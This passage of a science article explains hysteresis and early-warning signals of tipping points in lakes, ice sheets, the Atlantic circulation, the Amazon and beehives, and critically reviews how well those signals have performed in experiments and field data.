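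Lake Geneva may offer a cleaner case because its mud forms yearly layers that mix little. Taranu and colleagues examined a record of how much of the lake's deep water lacked oxygen, which first happened in the 1950s. They describe the record as possible flickering, and their statistical model indicated a loss of stability around 1970.

### An easier signal with a cost

Flickering can be easier to detect than slowing down. Observers can see a lake turn green for a summer without using a moving window or a null model, whereas a fall in the recovery rate may be smaller than the error of the estimate. Flickering is also better evidence of a second state than slower recovery is, since recovery can also slow before smooth and reversible changes.

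The drawback of flickering as a warning is that it consists of the events managers want to prevent. Each visit to the turbid state brings algae and dead plants, even if the lake later recovers. An observer also cannot tell at the start of a visit whether the lake is flickering again or has shifted for good. If the disturbances that end a visit come at random, one that has lasted two years is no closer to ending than one that began last week.

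## Hysteresis and the difficulty of going back

Once a lake has settled in the turbid state, cutting the phosphorus inflow to just below the level at which the lake collapsed will not usually clear the water. This gap between the condition that causes a shift and the condition that reverses it is called hysteresis. The larger the gap, the harder it is to recover after a missed warning.

### The return threshold

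In the lake equation with b = 0.52, the clear state vanishes when the inflow a reaches 0.0735. The slope condition that located this point has a second, upper solution at x ≈ 0.96, which marks where the turbid state vanishes as the inflow falls. Putting it into the equilibrium condition gives

a = bx − x²/(1 + x²) ≈ 0.4992 − 0.4796 ≈ 0.0196

The inflow therefore has to fall to about a quarter of the level that caused the collapse. As it does, the phosphorus in the water drops by only a third, from 1.44 to 0.96. Once the inflow is just below the return threshold, the phosphorus falls to about 0.04.

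The sediment causes this gap. Just after the collapse, the lake receives 0.0735 units of phosphorus from the land and about 0.67 from its own mud, so even a complete halt to farming would at first remove only a tenth of the total. Recycling from the mud weakens only as x declines, and x declines only slightly until the inflow is very low.

The size of the gap depends on b, the rate at which the lake loses phosphorus relative to the rate at which its mud can release it.

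| Loss rate b | Clear lake collapses at | Turbid lake recovers at | Recovery inflow as a share of collapse inflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.062 | no inflow is low enough | none |
| 0.52 | 0.0735 | 0.0196 | 27% |
| 0.56 | 0.087 | 0.056 | 65% |
| 0.60 | 0.102 | 0.090 | 88% |

The gap closes at b ≈ 0.65, where the fold disappears. At b = 0.5 the return threshold is zero, and for smaller b it is negative, so recovery would require removing phosphorus from the lake.

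A lake that recovers after a deep cut in inflow and one that never does can differ by only 8 percent in b, and estimates of b for real lakes are much less certain than that. The value of b can also fall while managers wait. Slides from a lecture by Carpenter at ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, describe how phosphorus that builds up in the mud weakens the clear state and strengthens the turbid one. In the equation, this buildup raises the maximum recycling rate, which lowers b. If that rate rose by only 5 percent, b would fall from 0.52 to 0.495, and no cut in inflow could restore the lake.

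### What "irreversible" can mean

In the strictest sense, a change is irreversible if no reduction in the driver brings the old state back. Carpenter and colleagues use the word this way for lakes that cannot recover through cuts in phosphorus input alone. Such a lake may still respond to a push, such as removing phosphorus already in the water. With b = 0.48 and no inflow, the turbid state is at x = 1.33 and the hilltop is at 0.75, so removing a little under half of the phosphorus at once would carry the lake into the clear valley. It would then stay clear at any inflow below 0.062.

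People also call a change irreversible when the return threshold exists but lies far below the collapse threshold. The lake with b = 0.52 can recover, but a farming region may be unwilling to cut its phosphorus by three quarters.

A reversible change can also take longer than a human lifetime to undo. Recovery is slow just past the return threshold for the same reason that collapse is slow just past the fold. As x passes 0.96, it falls at a rate of 0.0196 − a. This rate is 0.0046 per unit of time at an inflow of a = 0.015, and about four times as fast at zero inflow. Cutting the inflow well below the threshold therefore makes recovery faster as well as more certain.

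The driver itself may also be slow to reverse. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium* reports Carpenter's work on Lake Mendota, where the surrounding soils hold so much phosphorus from past fertiliser that erosion will keep carrying it into the lake long after farmers change their practices. This would delay recovery even if the lake had no hysteresis. Carpenter proposes better soil management, including new ways to remove phosphorus from over-enriched land.

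### Lakes that recovered and one that did not

Lake Tegel and Schlachtensee in Berlin recovered after engineers stripped phosphorus from the main inflow and reduced the load 40- to 100-fold, according to Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt, 2011). The recoveries show that a large enough cut can work, but they provide little evidence about hysteresis. A 40-fold cut would bring the model lake with b = 0.52 below its return threshold even from an inflow ten times higher than the one that made it collapse.

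Cutting nutrients alone did not clear Lake Veluwe. In 1979 the authorities reduced its phosphorus load from more than 3 grams per square metre a year to about 1. Ibelings and colleagues report that phosphorus and algae in the water promptly fell to about a quarter of their peaks, but the water stayed murky. Wind and bream, a fish that feeds by digging in the lake bed, kept stirring up the mud. Stoneworts, the plants that had once covered the bed, had disappeared when phosphorus was above 0.20 milligrams per litre. They began to return around 1990, when it was below 0.10, and only in the shallows.

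Fishing then reduced the bream from 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare. The stoneworts spread into deeper water, zebra mussels came back and filtered out algae, and by 1996 the whole lake was clear, 17 years after the nutrient cut. When dredging and record rainfall clouded the water in 2002, it cleared again the next year.

Removing fish changes the state of the ecosystem rather than the nutrients flowing into it, so it works like a push over the hilltop. The push probably worked only because the nutrient cut had already made the turbid valley shallower. A run of severe winters in the 1980s also helped by breaking the dominance of a cyanobacterium that thrives in the shade it creates. Ibelings and colleagues think full recovery would have been unlikely without the fish removal, but acknowledge that field data alone can't prove it.

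Lake Veluwe also shows that the gap need not come from phosphorus in the mud. Ibelings and colleagues found that release from the sediment mattered little, partly because managers flushed the lake each winter with water low in phosphorus. The lake equation reproduces the shape of Veluwe's behaviour but gets the mechanism wrong. A manager who took the equation literally would have treated the mud chemically instead of reducing the number of bream.

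According to the Resilience Alliance, a research network that collects such cases, a new treatment plant cut outside sources of phosphorus to Shagawa Lake in Minnesota by 80 percent in 1973. The lake's oxygen-starved conditions had not reversed by 1981, because the sediment kept releasing phosphorus. Eight years is too short to tell whether the lake was recovering slowly or would not recover at all. In the model with b = 0.52, an 80 percent cut in inflow leads to a slow recovery if the inflow started just above the collapse threshold, and to none if it started at twice that level.

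*Status of Earth system tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues, 2025) gives typical thresholds across many lakes of 80 to 120 milligrams of phosphorus per cubic metre for collapse and 40 to 60 for recovery. Veluwe's plants likewise returned at about half the concentration at which they had vanished. These ratios are for phosphorus in the water, so they are not directly comparable with the lake equation's ratio, which is for phosphorus inflow. *Critical phosphorus loading of different types of shallow lakes*, which uses inflow, found with a detailed lake model that recovery often occurs at a lower load than collapse, and that both thresholds depend on the type of lake.

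### Testing for hysteresis

The standard test for hysteresis is to raise the driver slowly until the system shifts, then lower it at the same speed and plot the state against the driver in both directions. If the two curves differ, the system may have hysteresis.

A gap between the paths up and down may also just be a lag. The lake with b = 0.8 has no fold, but near an inflow of 0.21 its recovery rate k is only 0.15. If the inflow rises or falls by 0.001 per unit of time, the lake's state matches the inflow about 7 time units earlier (1/0.15). The lake therefore reaches a given phosphorus level at an inflow about 0.007 above the equilibrium value on the way up and about 0.007 below it on the way down. The apparent gap of 0.013 is as wide as the real gap of a lake with b = 0.6.

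Repeating the test at half the speed distinguishes the two cases, because a gap caused by lag shrinks by half and a real one mostly remains. A better test is to hold the driver constant at a value inside the gap, start one run from each state, and wait. If the runs stay apart, the system has two stable states.

Researchers can push a model or a tank of algae through a transition and back, but they cannot do this with an ice sheet. A record of one abrupt shift is weaker evidence of hysteresis because it covers only one direction. The same jump could come from a steep but reversible response, a sudden change in the driver, or one large disturbance. Lake Veluwe's record is unusually useful because it covers both the loss and the return of the plants, although Ibelings and colleagues had to reconstruct plant cover for most of the 1960s from counts of swans and other birds that ate the plants.

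Ibelings and colleagues also point out that from 1986 to 1995 the water was clear over the stoneworts and turbid elsewhere in the lake. This is evidence that two states can exist at the same nutrient level, but the turbid parts were also deeper, so conditions were not identical.

### Ice sheets

The Greenland ice sheet holds enough water to raise sea level by about 7 metres. In its main feedback, melting lowers the surface into warmer air, which makes the ice melt faster. If the ice disappeared, new snow would have to survive the summer on low ground, where the air is much warmer than on top of the present ice sheet. Regrowth would therefore require a colder climate than the existing ice needs to survive.

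Armstrong McKay and colleagues put Greenland's threshold between 0.8 and 3.4°C of warming above pre-industrial levels. The range is wide partly because model estimates differ. Down To Earth's *Climate tipping points sound scary, especially for ice sheets and oceans* contrasts an estimate of 1.6°C with a more recent one of 2.7°C. Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks*, which summarises the same 2025 assessment, puts the likely tipping point for both Greenland and West Antarctica at around 1.5°C.

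Armstrong McKay and colleagues describe a coupled model of climate and ice in which, once southern Greenland had lost ice equivalent to more than 0.4 metres of sea level, full regrowth required greenhouse gases below their pre-industrial level and took tens of thousands of years. Greenland's loss would therefore be irreversible in two of the senses above, since regrowth needs a much lower driver and far more time than any society can plan for. The collapse would also be slow, taking 1,000 to 10,000 years, so a brief overshoot of the threshold need not cause it.

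Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on ground below sea level that slopes down inland. As the edge of the ice retreats, it reaches thicker ice, which flows into the sea faster. Armstrong McKay and colleagues keep the West Antarctic threshold at 1 to 3°C of warming but suggest a precautionary limit of 0.5°C, which the world has already passed. They cite one modelling study that found a tipping point may already have been crossed in the Amundsen Sea sector and another that found it had not. They expect strong hysteresis if the ice on East Antarctica's high ground, which has a threshold of 6 to 10°C, were lost.

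Sediment cores indicate that West Antarctica was still free of ice when the Antarctic ice sheet first formed, around 34 million years ago. This suggests that ice needs colder conditions to form there than in the east. This evidence on regrowth is not a direct test of hysteresis, because the land has changed shape since then.

Losses of glaciers and sea ice look more reversible than losses of ice sheets. Yeni Şafak's *UN-backed reports warn of 'irreversible' damage if 1.5C warming exceeded* (2026) covers two assessments that conclude that returning to 1.5°C or below would start some regrowth of glaciers and sea ice within decades to centuries. The assessments put the safe level for ice sheets nearer 1°C, or lower.

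### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm water north. Because this water is salty, it becomes dense enough to sink when it cools. Fresh water from rain and melting ice dilutes it. If the circulation weakens, it brings less salt north, which makes the water there less dense and weakens the circulation further.

Henry Stommel put this feedback into a model of two connected boxes of water in 1961. In a simple version with fixed temperatures,

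dy/dt = F − y|1 − y|

F is the input of fresh water and y is the salinity difference between the boxes, scaled so that the current's strength is 1 − y. When y is below 1, the equilibrium condition is F = y(1 − y), which can't exceed 0.25, so the normal current collapses at F = 0.25. When y is above 1, the current runs weakly in reverse, and the condition F = y(y − 1) has a solution for every positive F. The reversed state therefore persists until the fresh water input falls to zero, which is the same situation as the lake with b = 0.5.

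More detailed ocean models also have two states, though their return thresholds differ. Armstrong McKay and colleagues have medium confidence that the real circulation can tip. Global Tipping Points puts the likely threshold at around 2°C but stresses that the likelihood is uncertain. It is hard to say how far temperatures would have to fall to restore the current, because the direct driver in these experiments is fresh water, and a melting ice sheet may keep supplying it after the air has cooled.

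### The Amazon

Two feedbacks could hold the Amazon in a degraded state. Trees return rain to the air, so a smaller forest makes the region drier. Locally, thinner forest lets in grass, which burns and kills young trees. Researchers have found dense forest and open savanna under similar rainfall, as one would expect if both states are stable.

Armstrong McKay and colleagues now have high confidence that large losses of Amazon forest would be irreversible over decades to centuries. Their confidence that the forest could tip is high for local patches, medium for regions and low for the whole basin. Nine of twelve climate models run to 2300 showed some dieback, but at warming levels from 1.5 to 10.2°C. In a finer-resolution model that simulates individual storms, rainfall was less sensitive to deforestation, although the run was short. In Eos' *Earth's Climate May Go from Greenhouse to Hothouse*,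 Wunderling, co-author of a 2026 paper on tipping elements, said that Amazon dieback and ocean circulation are particularly hard to simulate.

Warming and deforestation both drive dieback in the Amazon, and people control deforestation directly. Modelling cited by Armstrong McKay and colleagues puts regional dieback at 3.7 to 4.0°C of warming without deforestation, and at 1.5 to 1.9°C if clearing reaches 22 to 28 percent of the present forest. Replanting could therefore raise the temperature threshold again. Suppressing fire could change the state of the forest rather than its drivers, as fishing changed the state of Lake Veluwe. It lets forest spread in savannas, so it might also help burnt forest close again if enough rain still falls.

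### Arctic summer sea ice

Armstrong McKay and colleagues now have high confidence that Arctic summer sea ice has no tipping point, although the Arctic Ocean could have its first ice-free day before 2030. Climate scientists once expected a tipping point because of a positive feedback, in which dark open water absorbs sunlight that ice would reflect.

Other processes outweigh the feedback. Open water loses heat quickly in the dark autumn, and thin ice grows faster than thick ice. In 2011 Steffen Tietsche and colleagues tested this by removing all the summer ice from a climate model. It grew back to its previous extent within about two years. Summer ice resembles the lake with b = 0.8, whose feedback steepens the change without creating a second stable state. Some climate simulations still show abrupt losses of summer ice, at between 1.0 and 4.6°C of warming, but Armstrong McKay and colleagues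 caution against calling such shifts tipping points without evidence that the change sustains itself.

It is less clear whether lost winter ice would return. In one sea-ice model, winter ice vanishes abruptly past a fold and does not return on the same path. In other experiments, modellers raised carbon dioxide and then returned it to the pre-industrial level, and most models still lacked about 1 million square kilometres of winter ice. Armstrong McKay and colleagues interpret this as long-lived hysteresis, but an ocean that had not yet released its extra heat would produce the same deficit. Holding carbon dioxide at the pre-industrial level for several more centuries in the same models would show whether the ice comes back.

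## How the warnings performed in laboratories, lakes and bee colonies

Hysteresis makes a missed warning serious because the shift is hard to reverse, so it matters how often the signals appear before a system shifts and how often they appear when no shift is coming. This is easiest to test in laboratory populations, because a researcher can worsen their conditions on purpose, keep other populations in steady conditions for comparison, and repeat the experiment.

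### Populations driven to collapse

In 2010 Drake and Griffen reported early-warning signals in populations of water fleas heading for extinction in a deteriorating environment. In 2012 Dai and colleagues reported that yeast populations lost resilience before they collapsed, and Veraart and colleagues ran a test on cyanobacteria. In a 2024 review, *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, Dakos, Boulton and colleagues regard the yeast and cyanobacteria studies mainly as proofs of principle, because the systems were simple or the conditions tightly controlled. They also describe a later experiment by Dai and colleagues with two simultaneous drivers. Each driver alone would have produced similar signals, but together they could produce contradictory ones.

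Some laboratory studies have looked for warning signals in the organisms' bodies and behaviour. Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, fed populations of a single-celled predator about 300 prey a day for 18 days, then split them between four feeding treatments and tracked their numbers and body size. Adding body size helped to predict collapse. Cerini, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment*, gradually poisoned populations of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond animal, which responded in a predictable sequence that included slower movement. Signals like these depend on knowing how a particular organism reacts to stress, so they lack the generality that made critical slowing down attractive.

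Warming experiments have given mixed results. In *Early warning signals detect critical impacts of experimental warming*, Jarvis, McCann and colleagues (2016) found slowing near an experimentally tested temperature threshold, but in a model fitted to measured growth rates, not in the populations themselves. *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic* (Jarvis-Cross, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the signals failed.

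### A lake pushed on purpose

In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) tested the signals on a whole lake. It was Peter Lake, which covers six acres in northern Wisconsin, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*. Small fish dominated the lake and ate the tiny animals that graze on algae. The researchers expected that adding largemouth bass, which eat small fish, would reorganise the food web from the top down. They used nearby Paul Lake, where adult bass already dominated, as the reference.

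Peter Lake began with 39 adult bass. The team added 12 in July 2008 and 30 more in June and July 2009. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 the lake also held about 1,300 young bass, which began eating fish as they grew. By mid-August 2010 the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of grazers and algae.

Floating sensors measured chlorophyll every five minutes each summer, and the team calculated the indicators over a rolling 28-day window of daily values. In July 2009 the recovery rate in Peter Lake fell close to zero and the lag-1 autocorrelation rose close to 1. Variance stayed high for most of 2009 and early 2010, at times far above that in Paul Lake, which had the same weather. Slow fluctuations also grew relative to fast ones. The signals appeared about 13 months before the food web finished changing.

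The warning signals appeared only after the food web had started to change. By July 2009 the extra bass had been in the lake for a year, and the amount of algae was already swinging up and down. The researchers had predicted these swings, because grazers and algae tend to cycle while a food web reorganises. Such swings raise the variance whether or not the lake is recovering more slowly from small disturbances. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the indicators can detect a food web that is already changing, but weaker evidence that they would have alerted a manager who saw nothing wrong.

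Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that they created ideal conditions, with a slowly changing driver, frequent sampling and a reference lake. They treated one lake and did not try to stop the shift after the warning, though a later experiment did.

### Lakes that nobody manipulated

Monitoring programmes rarely offer such conditions. In *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems* (2016), Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues studied five lakes with well-documented shifts, including Lake Veluwe. They chose 14 state variables that were expected to matter, given what ecologists knew of each shift, and cut each record at its abrupt step. Two variables had two steps, which gave 16 records. They tested autocorrelation, standard deviation, skewness and the ratio of slow to fast fluctuations on each record, for a total of 64 tests.

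The indicator moved in the expected direction in 36 of the 64 tests (56 percent). Autocorrelation rose in 10 of the 16 records, standard deviation in 9, and both in only 5. At least one indicator gave a warning in 14 of the 16 records, sometimes years ahead.

That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems. If each indicator were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, at least one of four would go the right way in 15 of 16 records on average. Here the ratio of slow to fast fluctuations rose whenever autocorrelation did, so there were only about three independent indicators, and the expected number falls to 14. The agreement between autocorrelation and standard deviation is also what chance would produce, since two unrelated indicators that rise in 10 and 9 of the records should both rise in 5 or 6 on average.

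Gsell and colleagues also compared each trend with trends in artificial records with no approaching transition. They repeated the comparison with different window sizes, and only 3 of the 64 trends were significant in more than half of the comparisons. They suspect that fortnightly and monthly samples were too infrequent for plankton that reproduce within days, although they found no link between sampling interval and failure. They had no comparable lakes without a shift, so they could not measure how often the indicators would give false alarms. Dakos and colleagues cite another 2016 study, by Burthe and colleagues, as highlighting the signals' failure on real data.

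The theory predicts warning signals before critical transitions, so poor results might only mean that most of the shifts in these tests were of another kind. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, therefore checked the type of shift before testing the signals. They split long plankton records from nine lakes around the world into algae and animals, giving 18 cases. They counted a case as a critical transition only if it had an abrupt break over time, a matching break when plotted against environmental conditions (a combination of water temperature, nitrate and phosphorus), two typical levels of abundance and some sign of hysteresis.

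Four of the 18 qualified: the algae of Lake Kinneret and Lake Washington, and the animal plankton of Lake Kasumigaura and Lake Monona. None of the nine lakes had both groups qualify. Some of the others shifted abruptly without meeting all the conditions. This fits the doubt that Davidson and colleagues raised using different evidence, from 902 lakes. O'Brien and colleagues call their classification a best guess, because hysteresis is visible in a record only if the driver has weakened again.

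The researchers then tested the warning methods on 44 series that led up to a critical transition and 242 that did not. The best method combined several plankton series and used an expanding window, which starts with a short stretch of data and adds each new measurement as it arrives. Its estimated chance of classifying a series correctly was 59 percent with monthly data and 71 percent with yearly data. With a single series, the expanding window reached 57 and 67 percent. The usual moving window, applied to a single series, reached 29 percent on yearly data, worse than guessing. The 95 percent range for the best result, 71 percent, was 47 to 87 percent, so even that method may have done no better than guessing. These figures also overstate performance, because the researchers chose the detrending method that worked best on the lakes that did shift.

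EWSNet, a neural network trained on simulated transitions, was right about 41 percent of the time on average, but its errors depended on whether its training data had been scaled. On monthly data, the version trained on unscaled data correctly classified 92 percent of the series approaching a transition but only 20 percent of the others. The version trained on scaled data correctly classified 12 percent of the series approaching a transition and 77 percent of the others.

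A method that catches 92 percent of transitions may still be nearly useless if it raises too many false alarms. At those rates, the unscaled version would raise about 40 correct alarms among the 44 series heading for a transition and 194 false ones among the 242 that were not. A series with an alarm would have a 17 percent chance of heading for a transition, compared with 15 percent for a series picked at random.

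The test may partly explain the poor results. O'Brien and colleagues classified a lake's algae or animals as a whole, then applied that classification to every genus in the group. Species differ in how strongly they show slowing, as in the model by Boerlijst and colleagues, where only the juvenile prey gave a signal. But a lake manager would have the same problem, since few lakes have been modelled well enough to know which species to watch. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that ecologists should move away from critical transitions towards more general measures of stability.

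### Ten beehives and three questions

Honeybee colonies infested with the mite *Varroa destructor* can collapse within a year or two. Bees keep a hive near 35°C in summer, and a cheap sensor can record how well they do so, so other researchers had proposed using statistics of hive temperature as a warning. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) asked whether a colony can show critical slowing down at all, whether realistic data could reveal it, and whether it would distinguish colonies that die from colonies that survive.

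In theory, a bee colony can show the warning signal. Proverbio and colleagues analysed three published colony models, all driven by the death rate of foraging bees. In each model, the colony shrinks to zero at a transcritical bifurcation, and recovery slows as the colony approaches that point. The health of a single bee might also have a fold, since the known influences on it include self-reinforcing loops, but researchers can't follow one bee's health over time because any reliable measurement kills the bee.

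The transcritical result makes the signal less valuable, because the colony shrinks visibly before it dies out, and a beekeeper who could count the bees would hardly need to measure the variance. With the parameter values that Proverbio and colleagues used, the simplest model has about 7,400 bees when a forager's daily risk of death is 0.25 and about 260 when it is 0.35. The colony dies out at about 0.355.

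To test whether realistic data could reveal a warning, the researchers simulated the simplest model at ten death rates between 0.25 and 0.35 and checked whether variance and autocorrelation rose from one rate to the next. With a year of data at each rate, they found no lasting significant trend, whether they sampled every few hours or every few months. A trend became detectable after about 1,600 days at each rate, or more than four years. Real data would be poorer still, because the death rate does not stay constant for a year at a time during a mite infestation.

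The real data for testing whether the warning would predict collapse came from ten hives in northern Italy in 2018. Mites infested five untreated hives in one apiary, while treatment kept the other five, 4 kilometres away, nearly free of mites. Four of the infested colonies collapsed, and all the treated ones survived. A probe in each hive recorded the temperature every 20 minutes from August to November.

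Proverbio and colleagues removed the seasonal trend and calculated each indicator using only the data available up to that date, as a beekeeper would have to. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means the indicator pointed the wrong way.

| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
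| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Daily minimum temperature | not tested | 0.48 |
| Shift towards slow fluctuations | not tested | 0.50 |

Mean temperature, which is unrelated to critical slowing down, did best. But with ten colonies, chance alone typically moves a score about 0.19 away from 0.5, so none of these results is clearly different from guessing.

An alarm based on mean temperature would not have helped the beekeeper much either. Proverbio and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated infested from healthy hives and noted when each hive first crossed it for at least five days running. With the 20-minute readings, all ten hives set off the alarm, the infested ones on a median date of 20 September and the healthy ones on 23 September. With daily averages, all five healthy hives set it off but only three of the five infested ones did. Proverbio and colleagues suggest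 that an imperfect alert a month early could still be useful, but an alarm that goes off in every hive doesn't help a beekeeper decide which to treat.

Variance and autocorrelation did often rise in the infested hives, and someone who looked only at those hives might have reported a success. Several things explain why they separated the groups so badly:

- Temperature is a loose guide to the number of bees. Some hives stayed warm between August and October while their colonies shrank, and others cooled in the autumn while their colonies held steady or grew.
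- Autumn affected every hive. In nine of the ten, the temperature changed its behaviour abruptly between 7 and 22 October, whether or not the colony was dying.
- Slow fluctuations already dominated the temperature records, far from the white noise that the standard theory assumes. There was little room for them to become more dominant as a colony weakened.
- Mite infestations, food shortages and bad weather can raise the death rate quickly, while the theory assumes a slow change.

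Handling the sensors at the end of September also coincided with sudden jumps in the 20-minute indicators. The indicators failed to separate the colonies that collapsed from the rest, even though the comparison was in one way easier than a real forecast. Every colony that collapsed had mites and stood in the same apiary, so any difference between the two sites could have helped the indicators to separate the groups.

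### Why the published record looks better

The literature as a whole gives a much more favorable impression. In a 2024 review, Dakos and colleagues found 887 papers published from 2004 to early 2023, of which 229 applied a warning signal to real data. The results were positive in 67.8 percent of those 229 studies, mixed in 24.7 percent, inconclusive in 4.8 percent and negative in 3.4 percent.

"Positive" here means only that the paper reported a warning. The warning may not be able to separate systems that shifted from systems that stayed put, which was the test that O'Brien and colleagues and Proverbio and colleagues set, and other researchers may not agree with it. The flickering in Lake Erhai would count as positive despite the dispute over how its discoverers processed the data. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a 2026 review, still calls it a robust early warning.

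Dakos and colleagues say that their success rate should be treated with caution, and one reason is publication bias. Researchers are less likely to write up null results, and journals are less likely to accept them. If 40 of 100 tests succeeded, and 90 percent of the successes but only 20 percent of the failures were published, readers would see 36 successes and 12 failures. A method that works 40 percent of the time would then appear to work 75 percent of the time.

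The review lists 65 indicators, 44 of which appear in only one study. Variance and autocorrelation, which researchers have tried most often, produced results ranging from positive to negative, while some indicators built for a particular system produced only positive ones. The tailored indicators may be better, or researchers may not yet have tried them on a case where they could fail.

Another problem is that most of the studies started with a system that had already shifted and looked for a signal in the data from before the shift. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares this with a California criminal case. A mathematics instructor testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the witness's description. The lower courts convicted a man who did match, but in a city of millions several innocent people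 might fit. In 1968 the state's Supreme Court reversed the decision because the chance that an innocent person matches differs from the chance that a matching person is innocent.

To see how the same mistake could arise with warning signals, they simulated populations that die out if they fall below a minimum size. They kept conditions constant, so no bifurcation was approaching, but 266 of 1,000 populations collapsed by chance. Variance and autocorrelation rose more often in the records just before those collapses than in the simulated populations as a whole, because a run of bad luck that fills enough of the moving window looks like slowing down.

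An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that researchers observe 1,000 lakes. Twenty are approaching a fold and will collapse, and 80 percent of these show a warning signal. The other 980 are stable, but 30 of them collapse by chance. The chance events that make them collapse also produce a signal in 30 percent of them. Of the 950 lakes that never collapse, 10 percent show a signal by accident.

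| Lakes | Number | With a warning signal |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching a fold, collapse | 20 | 16 |
| Stable, collapse by chance | 30 | 9 |
| Stable, do not collapse | 950 | 95 |

A researcher who studies the 50 collapses finds signals in 25 of them, or half, compared with a tenth of the lakes that survived. That looks like strong support for the theory, although 9 of the 25 lakes were not approaching any threshold. A manager, who does not yet know which lakes will collapse, sees warnings in 120 lakes. About one in five of these (25) will collapse, and only 16 are approaching a fold.

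Boettiger and Hastings do not count the 9 as successes, even though those lakes did collapse. While such a system is drifting towards the boundary, it is still far more likely to be pulled back than to cross, so a forecast of collapse then would usually be wrong. Their paper of the following year, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, adds that any unusually large excursion can produce the same false signal, whether or not a shift follows.

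A stricter method did better in their simulations. They fitted an equation for a system approaching a fold and estimated how fast it was approaching, rather than looking for any rise in variance or autocorrelation. For all 266 chance collapses, the estimated speed was indistinguishable from zero, as it should have been. They warn that this does not make the method immune to the bias.

Replicated experiments avoid the problem because researchers count every run, including those in which nothing happened. For a single historical record, *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), also by Boettiger and Hastings, recommends estimating the trade-off between missed events and false alarms before trusting an indicator. If the trade-off is poor, the record contains too little information to justify a warning, or to justify reassurance when no signal appears.

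## Warning signals in the climate system

Unlike lakes and beehives, the climate has no untreated copy for comparison, so researchers test warning signals on records of ancient climate shifts and on simulated collapses. They then look for the same signals in modern measurements.

### Ancient shifts

Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008) studied eight abrupt shifts, from the end of the ice-free "greenhouse" Earth 34 million years ago to the drying of the Sahara about 5,000 years ago. They used carbonate in Pacific sediment for the oldest shift, hydrogen isotopes in Antarctic ice for the ends of the last four ice ages, and wind-blown dust in Atlantic mud for the Sahara. Lag-1 autocorrelation, calculated in a moving window, rose before all eight shifts.

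If autocorrelation were as likely to fall as to rise, it would be unlikely to rise in all eight records by chance. But every record ended in a shift, so the result does not show how often autocorrelation rises when no shift follows. The result also depends partly on the method of analysis. In *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down*, Lenton, Livina and colleagues (2012) re-examined three shifts from the end of the last ice age with different windows and detrending methods. They found robust slowing before the end of the Younger Dryas, a cold spell that ended about 11,700 years ago, and less clear signals before the other two. Researchers still disagree about whether any warning signals preceded the earlier Dansgaard-Oeschger warmings.

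*Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) describes a harder test: predicting when an ancient shift will come using only the data from before it. Passing this test would not prove that a method can predict tipping in the coming century. In *Predicting tipping points*, Lohmann (2026) calls human-caused climate tipping a "zero-shot" prediction problem, because nobody can check the method against earlier examples of the same event.

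### Reading the Atlantic from its surface

Most of the debate concerns the Atlantic overturning circulation. It moves about 1.2 petawatts of heat across the subtropics (Lohmann, 2025, *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*), roughly sixty times the rate at which humanity uses energy.

Moored instruments at 26°N have measured the Atlantic overturning circulation continuously only since 2004. The circulation weakened until 2012 and then strengthened again, and the record shows no significant trend. The two-decade record is also far too short for calculating early-warning signals in a moving window of 50 years or more.

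Researchers estimate the past strength of the Atlantic overturning circulation from sea-surface temperature, which ships recorded long before anyone measured the current. When the circulation weakens, less heat reaches the subpolar gyre, a region of ocean south of Greenland, and its surface cools relative to the rest of the world. Researchers usually subtract the global average from the gyre's surface temperature, which removes most of the effect of global warming.

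In 2021 Niklas Boers analysed eight indices of the Atlantic overturning circulation, based on temperature and salinity from across the Atlantic. He estimated the recovery rate with a method that allows for persistent noise and found significant signs of slower recovery in all eight. He concluded that the circulation may have moved over the past century from relatively stable conditions to a point close to a critical transition.

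### A forecast with a date

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, estimated when the collapse would happen. They modelled monthly temperatures from 1870 to 2020 using the fold normal form plus white noise, with constants to match the units. In their model, the distance to the fold, m, stays constant until some starting year and then shrinks linearly to zero.

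They estimated the recovery rate k in each window from the variance and the lag-1 autocorrelation, then extended the downward linear trend in k² to zero to find the year of the fold. The best fit, with a starting year of 1924 and a 55-year window, put the fold in 2057. A second method fitted the full model to the individual measurements without a window and gave 2065. They then simulated 1,000 records from the fitted model and repeated the estimate on each, which gave a 95 percent range of 2037 to 2109.

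The method can be used without knowing the driver, provided that the driver approaches its threshold steadily. The fitted model matches the data well, and in climate simulations with slowly increasing fresh water, the circulation weakens along roughly the square-root curve expected for a fold.

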